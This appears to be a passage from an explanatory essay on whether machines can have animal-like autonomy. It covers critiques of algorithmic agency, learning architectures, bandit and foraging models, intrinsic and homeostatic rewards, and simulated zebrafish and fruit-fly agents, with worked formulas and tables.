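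Roli and colleagues argue that having a physical body does not help. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open a coconut and which has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. If the robot moved at random, it might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp, but it could not tell that this matters and that the block's movement to the left does not. Opening the coconut may take several such discoveries. None follows from the one before, and no measure of progress rises along the way, so the robot could succeed only by luck.

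Organisms find new uses for things. New Caledonian crows, for example, solve problems that require several improvised steps. Roli and colleagues attribute this to the crow's needs, which make some features of its world relevant and others not. They conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, and that AI built from algorithms cannot choose its own goals or exploit new opportunities.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that no algorithm can find the uses because nobody can list them. A program can search for uses without a list if it has a way to try things and recognise success. The robot's real problem is that it cannot tell which of its findings matter. A crow has the same problem, and its need for food does not by itself direct its attention to a sharp corner rather than a movement to the left. Roli and colleagues do not explain how the need directs the crow's attention,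 so they have not shown that a machine could not also pick out what matters.

The use of the term "ontology" is also doubtful. Roli and colleagues foresee the objection that a neural network learns its own categories from data, and reply that the training data, the algorithm and the evaluation function still fix those categories implicitly. But evolution also fixed a crow's senses and its ways of learning. If a system's ontology includes everything it could ever learn from its inputs, crows are confined to a fixed ontology too, and the argument no longer separates organisms from machines.

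Other critics reject the idea that organisms do anything beyond computation. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), argue that a Turing machine should be able to reproduce any process in an organism that gives a consistent response. They also ask how a simple organism judges whether its own state is good or bad. If it does so through a change in its structure, something must evaluate that change, and that evaluation must be evaluated in turn, without end. If a blind mechanism can make the judgement, it is hard to say what a machine would lack. They direct this argument at the tradition behind *Defining Agency*, but it also applies to Roli and colleagues.

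*Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) offers critics a different objection. It grants that ordinary computers cannot generate knowledge but holds that language models which keep evolving can do things a Turing machine cannot. If so, even a sound argument about Turing machines would not apply to them. The paper is a weak basis for an objection, though, since it describes itself as "pre-formal".

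Roli and colleagues also make their claim hard to test. They concede that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether agency is real or a sophisticated imitation, but argue that their account explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. They say that when a program surprises its makers, its behaviour was deducible all along. A fair test would have to settle in advance what counts as a use that nobody supplied. If a machine with nothing at stake then found such a use and kept exploiting it, that would be evidence against their claim. Some agents have come close to this by finding a technique their designers did not know of.

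Having to keep itself alive may explain why a creature's goals are its own, but not why it explores, learns or balances several needs. *E. coli* meets every condition for agency in *Defining Agency*, yet its memory lasts only about four seconds and it does little except run or tumble. Roli and colleagues infer that even bacteria must be able to improvise in some limited way, but the chemotaxis experiments do not show this.

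### Drives and skills from evolution

Another explanation is the long evolutionary history of animals' abilities. The essay on agency in The Transmitter, which gave the example of the mouse in the pantry, cites an observation that the computer scientist Hans Moravec made decades ago. Computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but struggle to match a one-year-old at perception and movement. People underestimate these older skills because hundreds of millions of years of evolution have made them effortless. According to the essay, agency is the extreme case of such a skill.

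The essay supports this with the history of machine vision. In the 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that the early visual cortex of mammals contains "simple" cells, which respond to edges at particular angles, and "complex" cells, which combine information over a wider area. This inspired computer scientists to divide vision into smaller problems, such as detecting edges, working out shape from shading and estimating motion, and they expected to combine the solutions into a system that could see. For decades the results were brittle, and systems struggled even to recognise an object in different light or partly hidden behind another.

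On this view, engineers are mistaken to expect goal-directed behaviour from connecting a perception module, a planning module and an action module. Neuroscientists risk a similar mistake if they think that mapping the circuits for fighting and mating explains agency. The hard part is explaining how several competing objectives together produce behaviour that stays coherent over a long time. The fruit fly experiments on food and courtship are a small example of the kind of explanation needed, because they trace a conflict between two needs to one signalling chemical.

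Evolution also supplies a starting point for learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for the point that no animal begins with a randomly wired brain. Human infants, for example, prefer to look at faces. This preference is little more than a liking for a dark T shape on a white background, but it directs their attention to the people they have most to learn from. Infants, including those with hearing loss, also begin to vocalise with sounds unlike the speech around them.

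The history of machine vision can also support the opposite conclusion, that engineers may be able to build autonomous machines without first understanding how animals balance their drives. Researchers eventually used AI to build vision systems that work. The essay concedes this and says only that it is debatable how much the success taught anyone about vision. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Richard Sutton argued in an influential 2019 essay that the biggest advances in AI came from large amounts of computation and very little built-in knowledge. Drives copied from a mouse would be the kind of built-in knowledge that Sutton expects to lose out.

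Autonomy may not require competing drives. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) cites the hypothesis that a single reward, pursued effectively in a complex environment, could produce broad abilities, because reaching even a simple goal there may require many skills. A defender of the evolutionary explanation can answer that natural selection was a huge search with a single measure of success, and that it produced animals with several drives. Machines that learn from one reward might also develop something like drives. That would support the view that autonomy needs drives, but not the view that engineers have to copy them from animals.

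This explanation predicts that the robot in the house will not manage several concerns of its own. Suppose it started to map the rooms, stopped to deal with a burst pipe and later went back to its map, though its developers had not built in any drives or told it whether the map or the pipe mattered more. Such behaviour, repeated over weeks, would count against the explanation, whereas success at a set task would not. The essay mentions that nobody could yet trust an agent to submit a grant application through a government website, but that concerns task performance.

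### Learning in one phase and acting in another

Dupoux and colleagues attribute machines' lack of autonomy mainly to the way engineers train them. They write that today's models learn "essentially nothing" after release. Before release, people choose and clean the data, train the model to predict the next piece of text, and then train it again on human feedback. If the world changes, experts have to adapt the model or build another. The learning therefore happens at the company that makes the model, whereas a child learns and acts from birth.

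Dupoux and colleagues divide learning into two systems. System A learns by observation. At six months, infants can tell individual faces apart in both humans and monkeys, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces because those are what they see. Language models learn in a similar way when they predict text. This kind of learning works well with large amounts of data, but someone has to select the data, and it is hard to tell causes from coincidences by observation alone.

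System B learns by acting. Children learning to walk do not start by imitating adults. They roll, crawl and wobble first. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to find a policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ], summed from t = 0 to T.

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. System B can find solutions that nobody has thought of, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward.

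Systems A and B can help each other. System A can predict the results of actions, so System B does not have to try every action, and System A's prediction errors can serve as an intrinsic reward for exploring. System B can move the eyes or body to collect better data for System A. Dupoux and colleagues say that the two systems interact constantly in animals, whereas in AI, engineers fix their sequence in advance.

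Something must decide when to observe, when to act and when to learn, and Dupoux and colleagues call this System M. Its input is a small set of signals about the agent's own knowledge (such as uncertainty), about things animals evolved to treat as important (such as an approaching object), and about the body (such as pain or low energy). It opens and closes connections between System A, System B and memory. They give the example of sleep, when the brain blocks movement and most of the senses while it replays memories and learns from them.

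Dupoux and colleagues propose that evolution shapes System M and that it stays fixed during an individual's life, so their explanation depends partly on the evolutionary one. To build System M, they suggest two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent lives a simulated life and learns under the control of its System M. In the outer loop, a search adjusts the agent's starting design according to how well the agent does over its whole life. Each life yields only one data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives. System M is still a blueprint, and they think that fully autonomous, broad learning is "probably decades away".

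Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn while they act, but in 2025 they described this change as imminent. They want agents to have a continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate exchanges, and to learn from the consequences of their actions without relying on people to judge them beforehand. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by working with a proof system, and became the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

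The agents Silver and Sutton propose would still get their goals from people. One example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep and activity for months and adapts its advice, but the user gives it the goal of improving their fitness. The proposal would therefore improve adaptation through experience without giving the agents strong autonomy.

The best objection to this explanation is that an agent can improve while its weights stay frozen, as the note-keeping agents did in the banking tests by Tablan and colleagues. Silver and Sutton accept this in a footnote, where they say a model is learning when it adjusts to feedback within the text it is reading. "Essentially nothing" therefore describes the model's weights better than an agent with a harness and external memory. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge methods that let models adapt after release, but call them minor variations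 on a rigid system and contrast them with children, who learn a whole language while using it.

How much an agent can learn from notes probably depends on what it is learning. The robot in the house can write down where the stairs are, but it would be harder to write down how to keep its balance on them. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many attempts a person and a machine need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to acquire a language. If an agent with frozen weights learned from its notes as fast as an animal or person, in a setting unlike its training, and still had the skill weeks later, that would be strong evidence against their explanation. That result would still be little evidence about exploration or competing goals, because a frozen model can explore within a single session.

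### More capable models and better memory

According to the remaining explanation, machines differ from animals only in degree, and longer training and better memory will be enough to make machines autonomous. Silver and Sutton think no new kind of machine is necessary, but they do not claim that more of the same training will be enough. They believe today's technology is a strong enough foundation for agents that learn from experience, provided that researchers choose the right algorithms. They also expect agents that only imitate people to reach a limit, and they call for new methods of exploring and of learning over long periods.

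One argument for the explanation comes from the theory of computation. Silver and Sutton cite work showing that a language model that can add to the text it reads can in principle carry out any algorithm. If Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues are right that organisms only compute, such a model could in principle do whatever a mouse's brain does. The argument does not show that any realistic amount of training would produce that behaviour.

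The record of past predictions is better evidence. Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that language models are agents, recall that critics of AI long considered open conversation and common sense out of reach for machines, because these seemed to depend on the skills of a living body. Language models can now hold such conversations and have passed tests of common sense that researchers designed to be hard for them. Developers have also added memory, planning, self-checking, tools and cooperation between agents, each to make up for a particular weakness. Barandiaran and Almendros consider it an open empirical question whether a system with these additions can behave as if it were a genuine agent.

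They also point out that errors accumulate when no person is there to correct them. If a single unnoticed mistake ruins a job, an agent that gets 98% of its steps right will complete a 50-step job only about 36% of the time. This is a weak objection to the idea that more capable models will close the gap, because such models make fewer mistakes and notice more of them.

A better objection is that most of the evidence concerns task performance. Making fewer mistakes helps an agent do what someone asks, but it does not obviously give the agent a reason to start anything. A critic would expect a stronger model in the house to follow instructions better and still do little without any. Supporters can always reply that the model is not yet strong enough, so their explanation is testable only if they commit to a trend. They should predict that each generation of models will explore more, remember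 more and handle more concerns at once in the house, without any change to the basic design. The explanation would fail if several generations improved greatly at set tasks but behaved no differently in the house. The jump in scores on games that come without instructions fits the supporters' view, although someone still decided what counts as winning.

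## Formal models of exploration and competing needs

Part of the dispute over autonomy is whether exploration, or balancing several needs, can be written as a rule. Researchers in statistics, ecology and neuroscience have done this for simplified cases, and their formulas show which numbers someone has to choose in advance.

### Two slot machines

The simplest model of exploration is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". An agent faces several machines, each with an unknown average payout, and pulls one on each turn. For example, machine A might pay 1 with probability 0.9 and machine B with probability 0.6, and both otherwise pay nothing.

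Regret measures how much the agent loses by not always pulling the best machine:

regret after n pulls = μ* · n − Σ μ_j · E[T_j(n)]

Here μ* is the best machine's average payout, μ_j is the average payout of machine j, and E[T_j(n)] is the average number of times the agent pulls machine j. Each pull of B yields 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 less on average than a pull of the best machine, so ten pulls of B yield 3 less.

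A greedy agent tries each machine once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. If A pays 0 on its first pull and B pays 1, A's average stays at 0 and B's stays above 0, so the agent never pulls A again. Over 1,000 pulls, it earns about 300 less than it would by always pulling A. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains that the greedy agent fails because it underestimates the best machine.

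Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule that avoids this trap, called UCB1 (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). The agent pulls each machine once and then always chooses the machine with the highest score:

score = x̄ + √(2 ln n / k)

Here x̄ is the machine's average payout so far, k is the number of times the agent has pulled it, and n is the number of pulls on all machines together. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks when the agent pulls the machine and slowly grows while the agent pulls others. After the same unlucky start, the agent now behaves like this:

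| Pull | A's average | A's score | B's average | B's score | Choice | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | A | 0 |
| 2 | – | – | – | – | B | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.18 | 1 | 2.18 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.48 | 0.5 | 1.55 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.63 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0.67 | 1.70 | A | 1 |

On the fifth pull, the agent explores by switching from a machine that has paid 0.67 on average to machine A, which has never paid, because it has tried A only once.

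Auer and colleagues proved an upper bound on UCB1's regret for payouts between 0 and 1. For two machines whose average payouts differ by Δ, the bound after n pulls is 8 ln n / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ. For A and B, that is about 186 after 1,000 pulls and 370 after a million, so a thousand times as many pulls only doubles it. An agent that chooses at random on one pull in ten will keep pulling B at least 5% of the time, so its regret grows by about 15 per 1,000 pulls and reaches 15,000 after a million. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown in 1985 that, in the long run, regret under any rule must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n, so a good agent explores less and less but never stops entirely.

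In the simulations by Auer and colleagues, an agent that chose at random less and less often usually did best when they tuned how fast its random choices declined, but did much worse when they tuned this poorly. UCB1 needs no tuning of this kind, but it assumes that each machine's average payout never changes. Researchers now also use bandit problems to test whether language models explore.

### When to leave a patch of food

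Unlike a slot machine's payout, the food in a pantry runs down as a mouse eats it. The ecologist Eric Charnov proposed the marginal value theorem in 1976 to work out when a forager should leave a shrinking supply. It should leave when its rate of intake in the patch has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, including the time spent travelling between patches.

Suppose a mouse finds 10 crumbs per minute when it arrives at a patch, and the rate falls to 10 · e^(−T/10) after T minutes. The next patch is just as good but five minutes away. After T minutes the mouse has eaten 100 · (1 − e^(−T/10)) crumbs, and its average rate is this number divided by T + 5.

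- If it leaves after 4 minutes, it gets 33 crumbs in 9 minutes, or 3.7 per minute.
- If it leaves after 8.6 minutes, it gets 58 crumbs in 13.6 minutes, or 4.2 per minute.
- If it leaves after 15 minutes, it gets 78 crumbs in 20 minutes, or 3.9 per minute.

The best time to leave is after 8.6 minutes, when the patch is yielding 4.2 crumbs per minute. Staying a little longer raises the mouse's average before that point and lowers it afterwards. If the next patch is 20 minutes away, the mouse should stay for about 15 minutes, until the yield has fallen to 2.2.

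Doubling the crumbs in every patch would not change these times because, as *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem* points out, the best stay does not depend on the initial rate. If patches differ, however, the forager should stay longer in richer ones, because it should leave every patch at the same rate of intake and a richer patch takes longer to fall to that rate.

*Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats* (Scholey, Apps and Humphries, 2026) reanalysed data from a game in which 39 people collected milk from fields that ran dry. The flow of milk started at 57.5 units in the richest fields and 32.5 in the poorest, and fell at a rate of 0.075 per second in both. An ideal player would therefore stay ln(57.5/32.5) / 0.075 = 7.6 seconds longer in the richest fields than in the poorest.

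Real foragers are less exact, and individuals left at different times under identical conditions in this game, in a similar one with 29 people, and in a task in which eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water. A model in which the chance of leaving rises as the reward falls was enough to explain this variation. Scholey and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the randomness, including noise in the brain and a need to be unpredictable to predators.

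The theorem also assumes that the forager knows how profitable the patches are, as *Grocery Shopping Under Simplified Marginal Value Theorem Predictions* makes explicit. An animal in a new place, like the worm among scattered patches of bacteria, has to explore to find out.

### Rewards an agent computes for itself

Slot machines and food patches both pay the agent. In a maze that pays only at the exit, or in a house where nobody has set a task, the agent may go a long time without any payout to learn from. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward:

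total reward = extrinsic reward + β · intrinsic reward

The designer chooses the weight β. Most intrinsic rewards belong to one of four families:

| Family | Intrinsic reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖² | The agent predicts 0 (lamp off) and sees 1 (lamp on): reward 1 |
| Learning progress | error before learning − error after | The error falls from 1 to 0.06: reward 0.94 |
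| Coverage of states | 1/√N(s) | Reward 1 on the first visit to a place, 0.5 on the fourth |
| Empowerment | max I(a; s′), over ways of choosing a | Four actions lead to four different places: reward 2 bits |

In the first formula, o is the agent's observation, a is its action, f is its learned model of what happens next, and o′ is its next observation. N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s.

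Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on the state that follows. It uses mutual information, the amount that knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach, so it is 2 bits at a crossroads with four exits and 0 in a sealed box. An agent rewarded for empowerment avoids dead ends, but it may settle at the crossroads and explore no further. DIAYN also uses mutual information, but it rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to distinguishable states.

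Prediction error has a serious flaw as a measure of curiosity because it stays high for random events that an agent can't learn to predict. Suppose a room has a lamp that always comes on when the agent presses a switch and a screen that shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent at first expects the lamp to stay off, and each press removes three-quarters of the gap between its prediction and the truth. For the screen, the agent already makes the best possible prediction, 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.25.

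| Visit | Lamp: error | Screen: error | Lamp: progress | Screen: progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0 |

In a room with a switch, a lamp and a screen of random dots, an agent that seeks prediction error presses the switch once and then watches the screen forever, although it learns nothing from it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. An agent that seeks new states can fail in the same way if it counts each new picture as a new state. A screen of 100 random black or white dots can show 2^100 pictures, so almost every one would be new. An agent that seeks learning progress gets no reward from the screen, and it has no reason to stay in the room once it has learned how the lamp works.

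In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared how agents explored a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In one version, the agents had an extra action that replaced what they saw with random numbers. An agent that sought prediction error, measured only on things it could control, visited 91% of the regions without the noise and 13% with it. Limiting the measure to controllable things did not help because the agent could choose when to produce the noise. For an agent that sought learning progress, the share fell from 77% to 67%.

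Learning progress was therefore the best choice with noise, but without noise several other methods covered more of the regions. It is also hard to measure, because the agent has to compare its present error with what the error would have been before it learned, and a single comparison can be misleading. Hou and colleagues trained a second network to estimate the earlier error. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that what counts as progress is still unsettled, and that existing formulas are only proxies for it.

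Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, raise a different problem: these rewards fade once an agent has learned what an action does, and the agent gradually stops taking that action. A zebrafish whose swimming has no effect, by contrast, gives up and tries again in much the same way each time. Their method, 3M-Progress, compares the agent's current model of the world with a fixed earlier one.

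### Hunger and thirst in one number

Curiosity does not keep an animal fed. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, showed how a learning agent could derive its reward from the state of its body. Each internal variable h_i, such as the level of glucose or water, has a preferred level h_i*, called its set point. Drive is the distance of all the variables from their set points:

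D = (Σ |h_i* − h_i|^n)^(1/m)

With n = m = 2, this is ordinary distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = D before − D after

Suppose a mouse is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

- One unit of food leaves a drive of √(2² + 4²) = 4.47, so the reward is 0.53.
- One unit of water leaves a drive of √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, so the reward is 0.76.

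The mouse drinks first. It is then equally short of food and water, so it might eat next, after which water would be worth more again. If it had not been thirsty at the start, a unit of food would have been worth 1 instead of 0.53. Thirst therefore reduces the value of food in this formula, and Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which one need weakens another in this way, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour. When both shortages reach zero, another unit of food moves the mouse away from its set point, and the reward is −1.

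A plain weighted sum gives a fixed reward per unit, for example 1.1 for food and 1 for water. An agent with this reward that takes one unit at a time will always choose food, however thirsty it gets, and will keep eating when it is full. If it looked far enough ahead, it might learn to drink so it could stay alive and eat more, but water would still be only a means to food. The can-collecting robot's reward has the same weakness because it weighs cans against battery charge at a fixed ratio.

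Some earlier models multiplied the amount of food by the degree of hunger. This makes food worth more to a hungry animal, but it also makes a larger meal always worth more, however large it is. If the mouse is 3 units short of food and not thirsty, a meal of 8 units is worth 3 × 8 = 24 in such a model. Under the drive formula it is worth 3 − 5 = −2, because the mouse ends up 5 units too full. Experimenters could test which is right by offering mildly hungry animals larger and larger meals.

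The exponents also affect how much each bite is worth. With ordinary distance and only one need, every bite is worth the same until the mouse is full. With n = 4 and m = 2, a mouse that is 3 units short of food has a drive of 9, which falls to 4, 1 and 0 as it eats three one-unit bites. The bites are worth 5, 3 and 1, so food is worth more to a hungrier mouse.

Because the agent learns from these rewards, it can also act before a need arises, which a thermostat that reacts only to the current temperature cannot do. In a 1980 experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The drop in temperature shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up at the cue kept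 its temperature closer to the set point over the whole day.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated variable in the body. Keramati and Gutkin note that it does not yet explain the reward of novelty. A designer who wants an agent to seek both food and information can add one of the intrinsic rewards above, but then has to choose β, the fixed weight of information relative to food.

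### Goals that last for seconds or weeks

Learning agents usually discount future rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its value (0.9^10), and one 100 steps away counts for almost nothing.

Keramati and Gutkin showed that a homeostatic agent needs discounting. Suppose one mouse with a drive of 5 eats at once, and its drive falls to 0 and stays there. Another waits while its drive rises to 8, stays hungry for a step and then eats until its drive is 0. Without discounting, the first mouse earns 5 and the second earns −3 + 0 + 8 = 5, so the agent would have no reason to prefer eating early. With γ = 0.9, the second mouse earns only −3 + 0 + 0.81 × 8 = 3.48. In general,

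discounted rewards = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of later drives

so whatever maximises reward also keeps the drive low along the way, provided that γ is less than 1.

The same discount factor has to apply to every goal, however, and a mouse's goals differ greatly in how long they take to reach. If each step lasts a second, a week has 604,800 steps. For a reward a week away to keep half its value, γ would have to be about 0.9999989, and the agent would have to work out which of hundreds of thousands of earlier actions had led to it.

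A hierarchy of policies makes this easier. A slow policy chooses what to do next, which researchers call an option, and a fast policy carries it out until it is finished. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) gives the example of foraging, in which an animal selects a patch and then approaches a tree, picks fruit and so on. If the slow policy chooses once every ten minutes, it makes only 1,008 choices in a week, and a γ of 0.9993 per choice is enough for the reward to keep half its value.

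The hierarchy also helps the mouse balance hunger and thirst. If the flour and the water were at opposite ends of the pantry, a mouse that looked only one step ahead would alternate between bites and sips and spend most of its time walking. A slow policy can commit it to the flour for ten minutes. But the mouse must also be able to stop when it hears the cat, so the designer has to build in a condition that ends the option early. The mouse also needs some memory of what it was doing, or it will not resume eating afterwards.

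In the standard version of this framework, what counts as a reward stays the same whichever option the agent chooses. Gershman proposes that an agent should also be able to choose its goal, and therefore what counts as a reward. The agent then risks persisting with a bad goal. People do this too, and Gershman suggests that such persistence may be useful when many goals compete for attention.

### Who chooses the set points

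Neither a homeostatic agent nor a mouse chooses its own set points. A designer chooses the agent's, and Keramati and Gutkin treat an animal's set points and exponents as values that evolution adjusts. A critic can say that the agent therefore pursues goals from outside, which Barandiaran and colleagues do not accept as agency. But if goals from outside ruled out flexible autonomy, mice would lack it too.

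However, evolution linked set points to survival, because mice with a bad set point for water died or left fewer young. A designer can give a robot a set point of 50% battery even if it would run equally well at 5%. The reply does not show that such a number matters to the robot the way thirst matters to a mouse. It also does not explain how set points change within a lifetime, since the theory keeps them fixed.

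In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) simulated a population that adjusted its own rewards. The creatures ate, reproduced and died. Each inherited a set of reward weights from its mother and passed on a version modified by its own experience. Over time, the population abandoned a harmful behaviour that had at first earned reward, and responded appropriately to new items in its world. Bailey did not tell the creatures to survive, but did supply the initial rewards, the possible actions and the rule for updating the weights, so the designer's choices still shaped behaviour, though less directly.

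Set points also leave out goals that meet no bodily need. Gershman describes an experiment in which four- and five-year-olds could take a pencil within easy reach or jump for a higher one. Most took the easy one when an adult told them to fetch a pencil, but they tended to jump when the adult invited them to make a game of it.

Gershman's explanation is that people are drawn to goals at which they will do better than they expect:

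appeal of a goal = value the agent would actually get − value it currently expects

If a child would reach a pencil placed high up often enough to make the attempt worth 0.7, but expects it to be worth only 0.2, the goal's appeal is 0.5. Once the child expects 0.7, the appeal is zero and the child turns to another goal. With this formula, a designer could specify how an agent chooses goals without listing the goals. Gershman has not yet turned the formula into a practical algorithm, and leaves open whether it would work when the number of possible goals is vast.

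## Simulated animals driven by internal goals

Several research groups have built simulated animals driven by intrinsic rewards, competing needs or survival alone. One group, at Carnegie Mellon University, also compared its virtual fish and fly with recordings from real animals.

### A virtual fish that gives up

Keller and colleagues built a virtual zebrafish to find out which intrinsic reward would make an agent behave like the real fish that stopped swimming when their efforts had no visible effect and later tried again. The agent's body has six links connected by five motorized joints, and the simulator computes the forces of the water on it. The agent sees through a camera that roughly matches a larval zebrafish's eyesight, and it senses the positions and speeds of its joints.

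Both settings show the simulated fish a striped pattern that slides past as if a current were carrying the fish backwards. In the closed-loop setting, the fish swims freely and can cancel the apparent drift by swimming forwards. In the open-loop setting, its head is fixed and its swimming has no effect on what it sees.

Their method, 3M-Progress (Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress), uses two models that predict what the agent will sense next from what it senses and does now. The first learns in the closed-loop setting, and the researchers then freeze it, so it keeps predicting that swimming moves the fish. The second starts from scratch in the open-loop setting and keeps learning there. When the agent rests, the two models make similar predictions, because the pattern drifts in the same way in both settings. When the agent swims, their predictions differ, because the first predicts that the drift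 will slow and the second has learned that it won't. The mismatch is the size of this difference.

If the reward were the mismatch itself, the agent would do best to swim forever. 3M-Progress instead rewards any departure from the mismatch's recent average:

average now = 0.99 × previous average + 0.01 × mismatch now

reward = |average now − mismatch now|

Keller and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, but this order fits their description of the average as a slow accumulator. Suppose the mismatch is 1 while the agent swims and 0 while it rests, and the agent starts swimming after a long rest:

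| Moment | Mismatch | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st step of swimming | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 100th step of swimming | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 300th step of swimming | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1st step of rest after that | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Swimming is highly rewarding at first, but its reward falls until the agent gets more from resting. The reward for resting then falls in the same way. Other curiosity rewards fade as the agent learns, but this one does not, because the first model never changes and so the mismatch doesn't shrink. The researchers also subtracted a penalty for effort to encourage the agent to try resting.

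They trained other agents with four established intrinsic rewards: prediction error, novelty, disagreement among three predictive models, and learning progress. These agents changed their behaviour for a while during training, but then settled into swimming all the time or not at all. The 3M-Progress agents were switching between the two states by ten million steps of training.

To compare behaviour, Keller and colleagues correlated the force in the agent's joints with the swimming signals of 11 fish around each switch. To compare brain activity, they used recordings of about 300,000 neurons and glial cells, and paired each cell with the artificial unit whose activity correlated best with the cell's. The 3M-Progress agent accounted for nearly all the variation in the cells' activity that any model could be expected to explain. It was the only model to match both behaviour and brain activity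 best, ahead of the other agents and several statistical models.

This match with the brain is less impressive than it sounds. Different fish respond almost identically during these switches, so a model has to reproduce only a few shared patterns, and each cell is paired with its best match among many units. Much of the proposed brain mechanism is also built into the reward. In the real fish, one group of cells signals failed swimming attempts and another adds them up. 3M-Progress computes a signal of failure and a running average of that signal. Keller and colleagues point out that a network learning to predict this reward should need units that do the same two jobs. They use this to explain why the fish has such cells, but it also makes finding similar units in the network weak independent evidence.

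The researchers also gave the agent an outside goal while the first model was learning, rewarding it for swimming to a target ahead and giving it time to rest there. They argue that this reward doesn't matter because only the predictive model carried over to the second setting. That is reasonable, but the researchers still chose the experience that formed the agent's expectations.

### A virtual fly with no task

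The virtual fish could switch between only two states. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual fruit fly a wider choice and compared 20 intrinsic rewards. The fly's body is NeuroMechFly, a detailed physical model of an adult female that can see, smell and sense its own posture. Every 100 milliseconds, the agent chooses one of seven behaviours, called primitives: walk forward, turn left, turn hard left, turn right, turn hard right, stop or groom. Fixed controllers then move the legs, using a step recorded from real walking flies. To groom, the agent replays a recorded clip.

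Each agent trained in arenas with obstacles and three odour sources, but got no reward for reaching the odours. It made 50 million choices over about 58 days of simulated time, split into five-second episodes. The researchers then froze the policies and copied a 2023 experiment by Brezovec and colleagues, in which nine flies with fixed heads walked on a floating ball in the dark. They switched off the agents' sight and smell and ran each one nine times for 30 minutes on a virtual ball.

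Nine of the 20 methods failed before any comparison with the brain. Three produced agents that never made a sharp turn, and six produced agents that turned in only one direction. One of the six, which rewarded gains in empowerment, made 134,808 right turns in 270 minutes, or about eight per second. A control agent trained to find an odour also turned only to the right when it was in the dark with no odour.

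The method that matched the flies best was DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2019. At the start of each training episode, the computer draws one of 50 skills at random and tells the agent its number. At first, the number means nothing. A second network, called the discriminator, receives the agent's sensations but not the number and tries to guess which skill the agent has. The objective is

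I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z)

where S is what the agent senses, Z is the skill and A is the action. The first term, mutual information, measures how much the sensations reveal about the skill. The second, conditional entropy, measures how varied the agent's actions remain for a given skill and given sensations. In the fly experiment, the reward at each step covered only the first term:

reward = ln q + ln 50

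Here q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill. The reward is 0 when q is 1/50 (chance level), 3.2 when q is 1/2, and 3.9 when q is 1. The training algorithm added a small separate bonus for varied actions.

For example, an agent can earn this reward by circling left whenever it has skill 7 and right whenever it has skill 12, because its body then moves differently for each skill. The reward comes at every step, so it favours lasting habits that keep a skill recognisable.

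The main comparison with real flies used the brain activity that weakly predicts a fly's turn 15 to 8 seconds ahead. Kutscher and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the direction of each turn from activity in that period. For the flies, they used recordings from the brain region where the signal appears, and for the agents, the activity of the policy network. They trained another classifier on only speed and rate of turning in the same period. The scores average the accuracy for left and right turns, so random guessing gives 50%.

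| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| DIAYN before training | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| NGU (novelty) | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
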